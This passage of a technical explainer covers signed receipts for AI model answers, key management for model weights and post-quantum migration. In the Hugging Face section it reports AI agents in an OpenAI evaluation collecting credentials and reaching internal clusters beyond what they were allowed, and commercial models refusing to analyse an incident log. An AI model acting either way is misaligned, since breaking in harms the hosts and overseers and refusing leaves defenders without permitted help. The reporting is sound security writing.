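Tags and signatures protect only the fields that go into them. The tool records include the number of results and facts such as the sender of an email, but the tag covers only the record's identifier, the tool's name, the time and the hashes of the input and output. Someone could change the sender's name and the tag would still verify. A checker would have to go back to the original output to notice the change.

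### Building a receipt

For the doctor's question, the AI company's server could make a receipt like this:

1. It hashes the request as the hospital sent it.
2. It hashes the complete response.
3. It adds the model's name, the time, the name of its signing key and a nonce, which is a random number that the hospital's software sent with the request.
4. It writes all the fields in a fixed order and format.
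5. It signs the result and returns the receipt with the response.

With invented and shortened values, the receipt might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request hash | 5d21 |
| Response hash | a83f |
| Model | M, version 3 |
| Time | 2 November 2026, 09:14 |
| Nonce | 7714 |
| Signing key | November 2026 |
| Signature | Sign(private key, all the fields above) |

Step 4 matters because programs can write the same data differently. If one writes a setting as 1.0 and another as 1, the hashes differ. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes sorting the field names, removing the spaces, writing 1.0 as 1, and rejecting any receipt in which a name appears twice, since programs differ in which value they use. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) uses an existing standard for most of this and also puts a label in front of everything the server hashes or signs.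 Without the label, someone might pass off a signature on one kind of record as a signature on another.

### Catching a changed word and an old answer

If someone at the hospital changes the stored answer from "Give 20 mg" to "Give 200 mg", the court's expert hashes the altered text and gets 19c6, which doesn't match the a83f in the receipt. If the forger also writes 19c6 into the receipt, the hashes match but the signature check fails, because the company signed a83f. Making a valid signature for 19c6 would require the company's private key.

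A replay is harder to spot because the replayed answer and receipt are genuine. Suppose a hospital program asks an assistant every morning whether the maker of an infusion pump has recalled it. An attacker on the network saves Monday's "No" with its receipt and sends both again on Tuesday, after a recall. The hashes still match the question and answer, and the signature is valid. The program can detect the replay because it sent the nonce 9052 on Tuesday and the receipt contains 7714.

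Software that sends no nonce can keep a list of the receipts it has seen and reject repeats, or reject old ones. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) recommends both, with an age limit of 300 seconds. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) notes that only the party that chose a nonce can use it to tell that a receipt is fresh. The court didn't see the hospital's program choose 7714, so it can't tell from the nonce when the exchange took place.

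A system that rejects repeats must still let people check old receipts. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) therefore separates verifying a receipt, which anyone can do as often as they like, from confirming a request, which the software does only once. An auditor can then check an old receipt without the system treating it as a new event.

A receipt contains no readable text, but someone can still use it to confirm a guess about the text. If the answer was "yes" or "no", anyone with the receipt can hash both words and see which one matches. Chueayen tells companies to treat the request hash as possibly personal data. Tsyrulnikov suggests mixing a secret random value into the text before hashing it, but then only people who know the value can check the receipt. The nonce won't work as that value if it appears in the receipt, because anyone guessing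 the text could include it too.

### Signing an answer that arrives in pieces

Chat services usually send an answer in small chunks as the model writes it, so the server can't hash the complete response until the end. Guan's AEX, published in March 2026 as an addition to existing AI services, handles this with a chain of hashes. Let r be the hash of the request as the customer sent it and e the hash of the request as the server carried it out. Leaving out the labels:

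h₀ = H(r, e)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(i, chunkᵢ))

The server signs the last value, hₙ. If anyone changes, drops, adds or reorders a chunk, the hospital's software computes a different final value. The chain starts from the request, so the same happens if someone attaches the chunks to another question.

An attacker can also cut an answer short. Suppose the chunks are "Give 20 mg daily", "but only if" and "the kidneys work normally", and the attacker drops the last two. Everything the doctor sees is genuine, but the signature that should come with the last chunk never arrives, so the software can warn that the answer is incomplete. For long answers, the server can also sign checkpoints. If the connection breaks after a checkpoint, the software can tell the doctor how much of the text it has verified.

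Sharif's simpler design sends one signature over the whole text at the end. In both designs the doctor may read several sentences before the software can verify any of them.

### Companies in the middle

Many requests reach the AI company through resellers, or through gateways that add settings or remove personal data. Some of these intermediaries are dishonest. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of 17 unofficial services that appeared in 187 research papers. The model failed an identity check on 45.83% of the addresses tested.

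An ordinary signature over the request and response would fail verification after any change, including changes the hospital wants. AEX lets the customer protect the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The last option also records which listed fields were missing, so if the hospital lists "tools" and sends none, a gateway can't add one undetected.

Each intermediary signs a receipt for any change it makes with the hospital's agreement. For example, if the hospital's gateway replaces patients' names with numbers, it signs a statement that the request with hash 5d21 became the request with hash 70be. The AI company includes this statement in its final receipt, so the hospital can trace the request it sent to the one the model received. AEX treats changes to answers the same way, but then allows no checkpoints, because a checkpoint covers the AI company's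 chunks and not the gateway's. The hospital's software therefore can't trust any part of a rewritten answer until the answer ends.

The hospital may never see the intermediate versions. It learns who changed the text and under which named policy, but not whether the change was sensible. It also has to decide which signers to accept, because a reseller that secretly runs a cheaper model can sign valid receipts with its own key, and only the signer's name would reveal the substitution. The software should treat a missing receipt as a failure, since an attacker who can't forge a receipt can still delete it.

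Guan built a prototype of AEX and ran it 100 times on one computer, with a simulator in place of the AI model. The median time to verify an answer was 0.5 milliseconds in the simplest case and 1.5 milliseconds for a stream that a gateway had rewritten. Verification therefore adds very little time to an answer that takes seconds. Guan didn't test AEX with a real provider or over a long-distance network.

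### The Internet-Drafts of 2026

Chueayen, Sharif and Tsyrulnikov each published their design as an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and publication doesn't mean that the IETF endorses it. No IETF working group has adopted any of the three.

Chueayen's draft, from August 2026, covers the least. Its receipt includes a hash of the request, the model's name and a decision such as "allowed" or "blocked", but not the response. A regulator could use it to check whether the hospital's filter stopped a request, but not to settle the dispute over 20 or 200 mg. The draft includes sample receipts for testing and expires on 9 February 2027.

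Sharif's draft tries to cover a model's whole history. The developer signs a record containing a hash of the training documents, then a record of the weights that refers to the first, then a record for each quantised version. Another record ties a signing key to the server that runs those weights, and that key signs the answers. An auditor can start from one answer and follow the signatures back to the training data.

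The chain can contain false statements with valid signatures. For example, a developer can falsely sign that it had licences for all its training data, and the signature will still verify. The server signs ten fields, but the response doesn't include all of them, and the draft sets no rules for their order or spacing. Two programs that both follow the draft could therefore disagree about whether a signature is valid. This version of the draft expired on 2 October 2026. When Sharif wrote it in March, no working service signed each answer in a way that tied it to a model version and its training data.

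Tsyrulnikov's draft ties each receipt to a TEE. It is the most detailed of the drafts and the only one tested on cloud hardware, but all the tests so far come from Tsyrulnikov's own company, Cyntrisec, which describes its software as a demonstration. In February 2026 the software produced receipts on Amazon's and Google's confidential machines, but it could carry out the draft's full check that the signing key belonged to the attested program only on Amazon's. The draft expires on 6 January 2027. Companies considering it should also read *Borys Tsyrulnikov's Statement about IPR related to draft-tsyrulnikov-rats-attested-inference-receipt*, a March 2026 filing that names Tsyrulnikov as the holder of, or applicant for, patent rights related to the draft.

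### Which model ran

A company can run a cheaper model and still sign its output as "model M, version 3". Adding a hash of the weights to the signed statement doesn't prevent this by itself, because a dishonest server can sign the hash of a file it never loaded.

One remedy is to run the request again. In *EigenAI* (2026), the customer's request fixes the software, GPU type, driver and random seed, so a second run gives the same output bit for bit. The operator signs hashes of the request and the output, and a checker who repeats the run can expose a false answer. The checker needs the weights and the same hardware, so the method suits open models better than secret ones. Tsyrulnikov notes that production services on accelerators generally don't give identical results twice.

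A TEE is the other remedy. If the program in the TEE loads the weights, hashes them itself and signs the result, a company can't lie about the model without changing the program, and a changed program has a different measurement. Someone still has to read the program to know that it does this. Tsyrulnikov adds that the hash identifies the files but not the exact calculation, because the software may quantise the weights after loading them.

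| Design | What a valid receipt shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Guan's AEX | Who signed this request and response, and which accepted intermediaries changed them | Which model ran; whether the provider added hidden instructions |
| Chueayen | The signer's decision to allow or block a request | What the model answered; which model ran; when the signer signed |
| Sharif | The provider's claims about the data, weights and server behind an answer | Whether the claims are true |
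| *EigenAI* | The operator's claim about a request, an output and a model | Whether the claim is true, until someone repeats the run |
| Tsyrulnikov | That an attested program signed these hashes, if the verifier also checks the attestation | Whether the GPU was in confidential mode; when the model ran |

None of these designs shows that an answer is correct. A user can ask a model to repeat a false sentence and receive it with a genuine signature. Sharif's draft lists this attack and recommends signing the request along with the answer, which helps only if people insist on seeing the request. A company could also withhold the receipts for bad advice, and the receipts it did hand over would all still verify.

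### A signing key made inside a TEE

The hardware could attest every answer separately. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that did this while running safety tests on a model. For each prompt, the TEE returned a new attestation covering the model, the prompt, the response and the model's test score. The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio of the unprotected processor's cost to the GPU's. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, so these figures are a poor measure of the cost of attestation itself.

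Attesting a signing key once, when the program starts, takes less work than attesting every receipt. The key is attested in the same way as a key that encrypts prompts. The program then signs each receipt with the private key, and a verifier who has checked the attestation once needs only the public key to check the signatures.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) measured both methods with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on an Intel TDX machine with an H100 GPU. When the models answered questions about a private document, hashing and hardware attestation added 0.07–0.13% to the running time. Using a key made inside the TEE added 0.003–0.005%, about 24 times less. In a second test, in which several parties compared private lists, the key reduced the overhead per party from 6–11 milliseconds to 0.42–0.62. The program also had to hash the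 model's weights once, at startup, which took 58–65 seconds.

The percentages are so small partly because the running time includes 8.6 seconds for a second model to check the first one's answers. Hardware attestation takes 10 milliseconds, which would still be only about half a percent of the 1.9 seconds needed for a plain answer. Speed is therefore a weak reason to avoid attesting every answer on this hardware, though it might matter more for a service that handles thousands of short requests at once.

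A single attestation is less secure than a new one for each answer. If an attacker exploits a bug and copies the private key out of the TEE, they can sign false answers on any computer, and every receipt will still lead back to a genuine attestation. If each answer needs a new attestation, the attacker has to keep using the compromised machine. Attackers who can forge attestations, as researchers did with the TEE.fail equipment, can defeat both methods.

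Tsyrulnikov requires programs to use the key only for receipts, and verifiers to compare it with the key in the attestation. A verifier that skips this comparison might accept a stolen key alongside an attestation from a different machine.

### Certificates for images and video

A chat answer normally stays between the customer and the service, but a generated image can reach millions of people who have never dealt with the company that made it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a standard for signing such files. The image generator attaches a signed manifest that records how it made the file and includes a hash of the content. It also attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms which company owns the public key. A viewer's software checks the signature, the hash and whether it trusts the authority. Guan treats C2PA as related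 to AEX, except that it records the history of a media file instead of an exchange between a customer and a service.

OpenAI has attached C2PA manifests to generated images since 2024. Anyone can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, and many websites delete manifests when users upload a file. So an image without one may still come from an AI model.

The clearest case of revocation involves Nikon's Z6III camera. In 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to it so that photographers could prove that a picture came from the camera. A user then found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned image with a new shot and sign the result. In September Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers also lost the use of theirs. The camera had signed something it should not have, though nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

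Image generators that edit uploaded pictures face a similar problem. Someone could pass a genuine photograph of a crime through an editing tool, get back a nearly identical picture with a valid record of AI editing, and use the record to cast doubt on the original.

### Stolen keys and old receipts

A thief with a company's signing key can forge receipts for any answer and any date, because the signer fills in the time. If someone steals the key in August, a forged receipt dated March looks exactly like a real one from March, so a court has reason to doubt both. Chueayen says the draft's format provides no way to tell them apart.

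A thief who steals the signing key can forge receipts and backdate them. If the hospital sends the hash of each receipt, as it arrives, to an independent timestamping service or to a public log that nobody can rewrite, it can later show that a receipt from March existed then. The forger can't add a March entry afterward. A log won't contain receipts that a company never submitted, and a hospital that starts using a log or timestamping service after the theft can't use it to prove that its earlier receipts existed before the theft.

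Replacing keys frequently limits how many receipts one theft puts in doubt. Sharif proposes three levels of keys. A root key in a hardware security module lasts years, each model family has a key that lasts months, and each server has a key that lasts days or weeks and signs the answers. Each key certifies those directly below it. The company would replace the server keys at least monthly. If it also destroys the old private keys, a later thief can't use them to backdate receipts.

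Old public keys have to remain available because people need them to check old signatures. In Sharif's draft, a replaced key stays on the company's public list for 30 days and then moves to its archive. If a patient sued two years later, the hospital would have to ask for the key from the company it is in dispute with. The hospital would be safer storing the public key, and the records that authenticate it, with each receipt. It also needs a trusted copy of the root key from another source, because a forger can put their own key in a receipt.

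A verifier also has to know why a key is missing from the list. Sharif's draft removes stolen keys immediately and tells verifiers to reject everything signed with them. But replaced keys also disappear from the list after 30 days, so a verifier who doesn't find a key has to check the company's separate revocation notices. Rejecting everything signed with a stolen key also discards the honest receipts from before the theft. Verifiers could keep accepting those receipts if they had independent timestamps and the company knew when the theft happened. Microsoft never found out how hackers had obtained its signing key, and a company in that position might have to give up every receipt ever signed with the key.

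### Larger signatures after quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public key. Its operator could then, without stealing the key, forge receipts dated to any year in which the company used it. Hospitals may have to keep records for decades, so this matters for receipts that companies sign today.

NIST has standardised a replacement called ML-DSA. In its middle-strength version, ML-DSA-65, a signature takes 3,309 bytes instead of 64 and a public key 1,952 instead of 32. A company that signs a billion answers a day would produce 3.3 terabytes of signatures daily instead of 64 gigabytes. Tsyrulnikov's receipts are typically under a kilobyte, so a new signature would be several times larger than the rest of the receipt. Sharif's draft sends the signature in a header of the web response, where it would take 4,412 characters, and some web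 servers accept only 4 or 8 kilobytes of headers by default. A long AEX answer with ten checkpoints and a final signature would carry 36 kilobytes of signatures.

Signing many answers at once saves most of the storage that separate signatures would need. Duddu and He arrange the hashes of several results in a Merkle tree and attest only the value at the top. With 1,024 answers in a tree, each answer needs ten 32-byte hashes to connect it to the top. If an archive stores the shared signature only once, it needs about 323 bytes per answer. Someone who presents a single receipt in court still needs the whole signature, and the server can't issue any receipt until the tree is complete.

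In Chueayen's and Tsyrulnikov's drafts, the format version determines the signature method, so verifiers know which method to use and a future version can switch to a new one. Neither draft defines a post-quantum version yet, and Sharif's leaves ML-DSA to later revisions. Until companies switch to post-quantum signatures, a hospital can have a timestamping service sign its existing receipts with ML-DSA. If a quantum computer later breaks Ed25519, the timestamp will still show that the receipts existed before anyone could have forged them that way.

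## Creating, rotating, revoking and destroying the keys

The longer a company keeps using the same key, the more data it puts at risk, but it loses whatever the key protected if it destroys the key too early. The usual reference on timing is NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57), whose current edition, Revision 5, dates from May 2020. Barker and Barker (2025) have drafted a sixth revision that adds post-quantum algorithms, but Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* advises organisations to follow Revision 5 until NIST finishes the new one.

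NIST describes a key's life as a series of states. A new key is in pre-activation until its owner starts using it. It is active while it protects new data, and deactivated once the owner uses it only to read or check old data. The owner can also suspend a key, declare it compromised if someone else may have it, and destroy it. NIST suggests encrypting with one symmetric key for at most two years, decrypting with it for at most three years after that, and signing with one private key for one to three years. Many keys in an AI service last only hours or days.

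### Creating and activating

A provider usually starts its inference servers from one saved disk image. If the image contains a key, every server has the same key, and so does anyone with an old copy of the image. The image should therefore contain no keys, and each server should request its own after it starts. Two servers restored from the same snapshot of a running machine's memory can also start with the same random-number state and produce the same keys and nonces, unless the software mixes in fresh randomness first.

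New keys also require calls to the key management service (KMS). If 200 servers each write logs for 1,000 tenants and generate a new data encryption key (DEK) for each tenant every hour, the KMS has to wrap 4.8 million DEKs a day, or about 56 per second. Generating a new DEK every day instead reduces the rate to a little over two per second, but a stolen DEK then exposes up to a day of one tenant's logs from one server instead of up to an hour.

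Activating a new key needs care because automated deployment updates servers in groups, often over several hours. If an updated server encrypts a reasoning block with key version 4, the customer may send the block back to a server that has only version 3, which will reject it. The provider can avoid this by deploying in two rounds, first giving every server version 4 for decryption, then letting servers encrypt with it once they all have it.

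### Rotating the keys to a one-terabyte model

Suppose the owner of the one-terabyte model keeps 12 encrypted copies in different regions and backups, all under one DEK, and wants to replace the key encryption key (KEK). The owner asks the KMS to rewrap the DEK. The KMS decrypts it with the old KEK, encrypts it with the new one and returns the result without revealing the DEK. This takes one call on 32 bytes, and none of the model's 14,902 chunks changes. The owner then stores the new wrapped DEK beside each of the 12 copies, tests that a server can load the model with it, and retires the old KEK.

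Replacing the DEK means rewriting the file. If one server can read, decrypt, encrypt and write a gigabyte per second, this takes nearly 17 minutes. Sixteen such servers could finish in about a minute, because each chunk is independent. The owner then has to send the new file to the other 11 locations, which takes about three hours over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. Running servers aren't affected because they keep the weights in memory, but both versions have to stay in storage until every loader has switched, so the 12 locations temporarily need 24 terabytes instead of 12.

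Automatic rotation of a KEK in a cloud KMS usually affects only new DEKs. That is enough for logs that the provider deletes after 30 days, because 30 days after the rotation no remaining log depends on the old key material. The weight file of a model released before the rotation is not rewritten, so it depends on the old material until the owner rewraps its DEK or deletes the file.

### When a key leaks

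Rewrapping a leaked DEK doesn't protect the file, because it changes only the encryption around the DEK, and the thief already has the DEK. The owner has to re-encrypt the file under a new DEK and delete the old ciphertext from all 12 locations.

Even re-encrypting the file helps only if the thief doesn't have it yet. Someone who copied the ciphertext last week can decrypt it with the leaked DEK, whatever the owner does to the remaining copies. A thief with a fast connection could also copy the terabyte during the 17 minutes one server takes to re-encrypt it, so the owner should block access to the old file before starting to re-encrypt.

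The leaked DEK also lets the thief forge chunks with valid tags, so the loader has to check the owner's signature on the files.

The owner of a key often can't tell whether it has leaked. Intruders who had permission to use a KEK for two hours never held the KEK itself, but they may have kept every DEK that the KMS unwrapped for them. The KMS log lists the DEKs unwrapped for the intruders, and the owner has to treat each as leaked. The log doesn't show DEKs that the intruders copied from a server's memory, so the owner should also treat every DEK that the affected servers were using as leaked.

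NIST's suspended state suits the hours when the owner suspects a key has leaked but has not confirmed it. Suspending the KEK prevents further unwrapping, and the owner can lift the suspension if the key did not leak. If it did, NIST advises against protecting anything new with the key and allows its use on old data only under tight control. Suspending a signing key is more disruptive, because the service must either stop answering or send answers without receipts.

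| Key | What triggers replacement | How to replace it | What happens to old data | What cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight KEK | A scheduled date; misuse in the KMS log | Create a new KEK and rewrap each DEK | The files stay as they are | DEKs that an intruder has already unwrapped |
| Weight DEK | A new model version; a suspected leak | Encrypt the whole file under a new DEK | The owner deletes the old ciphertext from every location | A thief's copy of the old file |
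| Log DEK | A time limit of an hour or a day; a leak | The server generates a new one and has it wrapped | Old records stay readable until they expire; after a leak, the provider re-encrypts or deletes them | Records that a thief has copied |
| Session key | Each new connection | The two ends agree on a new one | Both ends erase the old key, and there is nothing to re-encrypt | Recorded traffic, if someone later breaks the key exchange |
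| Cache secret | A scheduled date; a leak | Servers switch to a new secret | Old entries no longer match, and servers compute them again | Guesses that an attacker has already confirmed |
| Reasoning-block key | A scheduled date; a leak; a flaw in the checks | New blocks use the new version, and servers accept the old one for a while | Once the provider retires the old version, paused conversations lose their reasoning | Text already decoded from published blocks |
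| Signing key | A scheduled date; a leak; a signature on something false | Create a new key pair and certify it | Old receipts still verify with the stored public key; after a leak, only those with independent timestamps are reliable | Decisions people made on forged receipts |

The cache secret is the easiest to replace, since the worst result is some slower answers. A provider can change it daily without telling anyone. The reasoning-block key is harder to replace because customers hold the old blocks and the provider, which has no copy, can't re-encrypt them. Replacing a root key is also difficult if the provider derives each tenant's key from it, because every tenant's key changes at the same time.

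### Archiving and destroying

Developers often keep old versions of a model for comparison, and a retired model can still be worth stealing. Its wrapped DEK should be kept in an archive that the inference servers can't reach, because they don't need to load the model. If nobody needs the model, the owner should destroy the key.

The owner can retire a model by destroying one key if they gave that model its own KEK on its first day. If one KEK wraps the DEKs of five models, destroying it makes all five unreadable. The owner could instead delete only the retired model's wrapped DEK, but would have to find it beside all 12 copies of the file. Quantised versions and fine-tuned copies have their own DEKs, so the owner has to put them under the same KEK or keep a list of them.

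Destroying a key is permanent, so cloud services delay it. Amazon's KMS makes the owner wait between 7 and 30 days, and the key doesn't work during that time. If a program that still needs the key fails, someone can notice and cancel the deletion. This works well for a log key, which servers use every day, but not for the key to an archived model that researchers open once a year, because the wait can end before anyone tries to use it. The owner should therefore check when a key was last used before scheduling its deletion.

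### Separating administrators from users

NIST recommends dividing control over keys so that no single person can misuse one unnoticed. In a KMS, administrators should be able to create keys, schedule rotation and edit policies but not decrypt, while services should be able to decrypt but not edit policies. A third group should be able to read the log but not change it or switch it off.

Automated deployment can undermine this division. The system that starts inference servers also gives each one an identity, and in many companies it can create new identities with any permissions. An attacker who takes over this system can start a server with an identity that the key policy already allows and run their own program on it, without changing the policy. The owner can limit the deployment system to a fixed list of identities and require a second person to approve any change to that list. If the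 KMS releases the weight DEK only to attested programs, the attacker also needs an approved program.

NIST also advises using each key for only one purpose, partly because different uses need different lifetimes. A provider should destroy an old private signing key so that nobody can backdate receipts with it, but it has to keep an old decryption key as long as it keeps the data that the key decrypts. If one KEK protects both abuse logs that expire after 30 days and session transcripts that the customer keeps for six years, the provider can't destroy the KEK after 30 days to make backup copies of the abuse logs unreadable, because the transcripts would become unreadable too.

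Weight keys are normally decrypted in a very regular pattern, so an alarm can detect departures from it. If 200 servers start in a morning, the log should show about 200 unwrappings of the weight DEK, each from a machine that the deployment system started moments earlier. Even one unwrapping without a matching start is worth investigating immediately. Refused requests are also worth an alert, because intruders who don't yet know what their stolen permissions allow tend to try several operations. An alarm could suspend the key automatically, but a false alarm would then stop the service.

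### Stolen credentials at Hugging Face

A KMS identifies a caller by its credentials, typically a token stored on the server, so anyone who copies the token can get the KMS to unwrap DEKs without breaking AES or stealing a KEK.

In July 2026 an intrusion exposed credentials of this kind at Hugging Face. The intruders were AI agents, and OpenAI (2026) describes the events as a security incident during an evaluation of its models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents collected cloud and cluster credentials and used their access to reach several internal clusters over a weekend. They also accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, which the disclosure doesn't list individually. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and found that its software packages were clean. When it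 published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. At the end of the month, OpenAI was still examining the effect on other companies.

Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, removed them from the clusters and rebuilt the affected machines. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that it then began revoking and replacing the affected credentials and tokens. The order matters because an intruder who still controls a machine can read its new credentials. The company also replaced other secrets as a precaution and recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

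Hugging Face used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out which credentials the agents had touched. Commercial models refused because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials out of another company's prompt logs.

Short-lived credentials would have limited the harm mainly after the intruder had left the machine. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who copied it yesterday, but an intruder still on the machine gets a new one every hour.

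Customers of a model host face the same problem with their tokens. If the hospital stores a private adapter there and a thief gets a token that can read it, the host decrypts the file and sends it to the thief. The hospital could encrypt the adapter before uploading it and keep the DEK in its own KMS, so that the token alone would give the thief only ciphertext, but then the host could no longer run the adapter.

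### Outages from disabled keys

When a company disables a key by mistake, the effects depend on what the key protects. Disabling a log KEK stops the service from reading and writing logs once the cached DEKs expire. Disabling a weight KEK has no effect at first, because running servers already have the weights in memory. Failures start when servers have to load the weights, which happens after a crash, when a new software version restarts the fleet, or when the service adds servers for the morning peak. That may be hours or days later, so the engineers on duty may not connect the failures with the disabled key.

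The worst time to discover the mistake is during a deployment that restarts all 200 servers at once. Restarting a few first and waiting for them to load the weights would reveal it while the others are still serving requests. Regularly testing that an otherwise idle server can unwrap the weight DEK would reveal it sooner.

Fear of outages can also stop a company from rotating keys at all, as happened with Microsoft's signing keys. Frequent automatic rotation is safer than rare manual rotation, because the company finds out quickly if some server can't handle a new key.

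### What AI-found attacks mean for the algorithms

Sometimes the algorithm needs replacing as well as the key. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods behind most TLS connections, attestations and receipts. Stored weights, logs and reasoning blocks depend mostly on AES-256, HMAC and HKDF, symmetric algorithms that a quantum computer would only partly weaken.

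AI systems found new attacks on several algorithms in 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that in July a Claude model improved the known attacks on versions of AES with fewer rounds than the standard requires. The result doesn't affect full AES, so it is no reason to re-encrypt weights or logs.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on a shared key. The attack beats earlier methods only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. A panel of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the panel still recommended moving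 to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. For receipts, that would mean ML-DSA-87, whose 4,627-byte signatures are about 40% larger than those of ML-DSA-65.

#### Doubts about P-256

The more urgent warning is about unpublished attacks. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But a joint statement with two other agencies said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* says the statement did not name the affected algorithms.

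Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says Mozilla understands that there has been a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely used public-key system. Mozilla's cryptographers assume that a well-resourced state might now be able to break such a system. Several cryptographers suspect that the system is P-256, an elliptic curve used in web certificates. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys, but gives no reason for the timing. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, said in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* that nothing indicated the browser makers believed P-256 could be broken in practice today.

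AI services use the curve in at least two places. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that journalists found P-256 keys in the certificate chains of OpenAI, ChatGPT and Anthropic's API. Someone who worked out a certificate authority's private key could issue a false certificate for the API's address, pose as the service and collect prompts and API keys. Intel's processors also sign TDX attestations with P-256 keys. Someone who worked out one of those private keys could forge attestations, as the TEE.fail researchers did, but without opening a server.

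Ed25519, which most of the receipt designs use, relies on a different curve of about the same size. Nobody has publicly said that the new attacks work on it. Mozilla is being cautious about X25519, the related key-exchange algorithm. When a post-quantum exchange isn't available, it will rank the larger curve P-384 above both X25519 and P-256. A company that issues receipts has the same reason for caution.

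#### Migrating to post-quantum algorithms

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once breaking the key exchange becomes practical, so key exchange is the first thing to replace. The usual replacement, X25519MLKEM768, combines an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM, and an attacker has to break both to get the session key. Mozilla says 52% of the secure connections Firefox opens already have post-quantum protection. An AI provider should also check its internal connections, since the link between the KMS and the inference servers carries the DEKs.

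A single recorded session on that link can be enough to expose a model's weights. Even with attested release, a dishonest host could keep the KMS's encrypted reply and the encrypted weights, and read both once someone breaks the key exchange that protects the DEK. Forward secrecy doesn't help, because the attacker computes the session's secret from the recorded messages without stealing a key. Cloudflare (2026) therefore advises replacing secrets that have passed through older algorithms after upgrading the connection. For weights, this means creating a new DEK and re-encrypting them in full, which doesn't protect ciphertext that an attacker has already copied.

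Long-lived keys that a company stores in many places are exposed in a similar way. Cloudflare, which handles regional decryption for OpenAI, also sells GeoKey Manager, which restricts where its servers may use a customer's decryption key. Owen's *What Cloudflare's post-quantum GeoKey Manager changes* (2026) explains that Cloudflare copies the wrapped key to servers worldwide but gives the key that unwraps it only to servers it has verified as being in the chosen region. The request fails anywhere else. An attacker could take the wrapped key from the least protected country and wait until the wrapping algorithm can be broken. Cloudflare's *Bringing post-quantum cryptography to geographically fenced key management* (2026) announced a redesign in October that combines older and post-quantum methods to prevent this. The redesign is in closed beta, with general release planned for early 2027.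 GeoKey Manager does not control where Cloudflare routes or inspects the traffic.

Replacing signatures is a little less urgent, because an attacker has to forge one while somebody still accepts it, but it is also harder. No publicly trusted certificate authority issues post-quantum certificates yet, so for the March deadline an AI service can only move to a stronger conventional certificate, with RSA or P-384. Chrome plans to support a post-quantum format, Merkle Tree Certificates, in early 2027. Signing keys built into processors are a bigger obstacle, because a cloud company may have to replace the chips.

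Cloudflare had planned to be fully post-quantum by 2029, but on 3 December it moved the date up to 2027 because AI had sped up the research. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* lists later deadlines for American government agencies: the end of 2030 for key exchange on their most important systems, 2031 for signatures on those systems, and 2035 for everything else.

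Both the panel and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advise designing systems so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly. In an AI pipeline, each encrypted chunk, log record and receipt should carry the name of its algorithm as well as its key version, so that old and new algorithms can coexist during the change. The name belongs in the associated data or among the signed fields, where nobody can alter it unnoticed. Verifiers also need their own list of acceptable algorithms. Otherwise, someone who can break an old algorithm could work out a signing key, forge a receipt that names that algorithm, and have it accepted.
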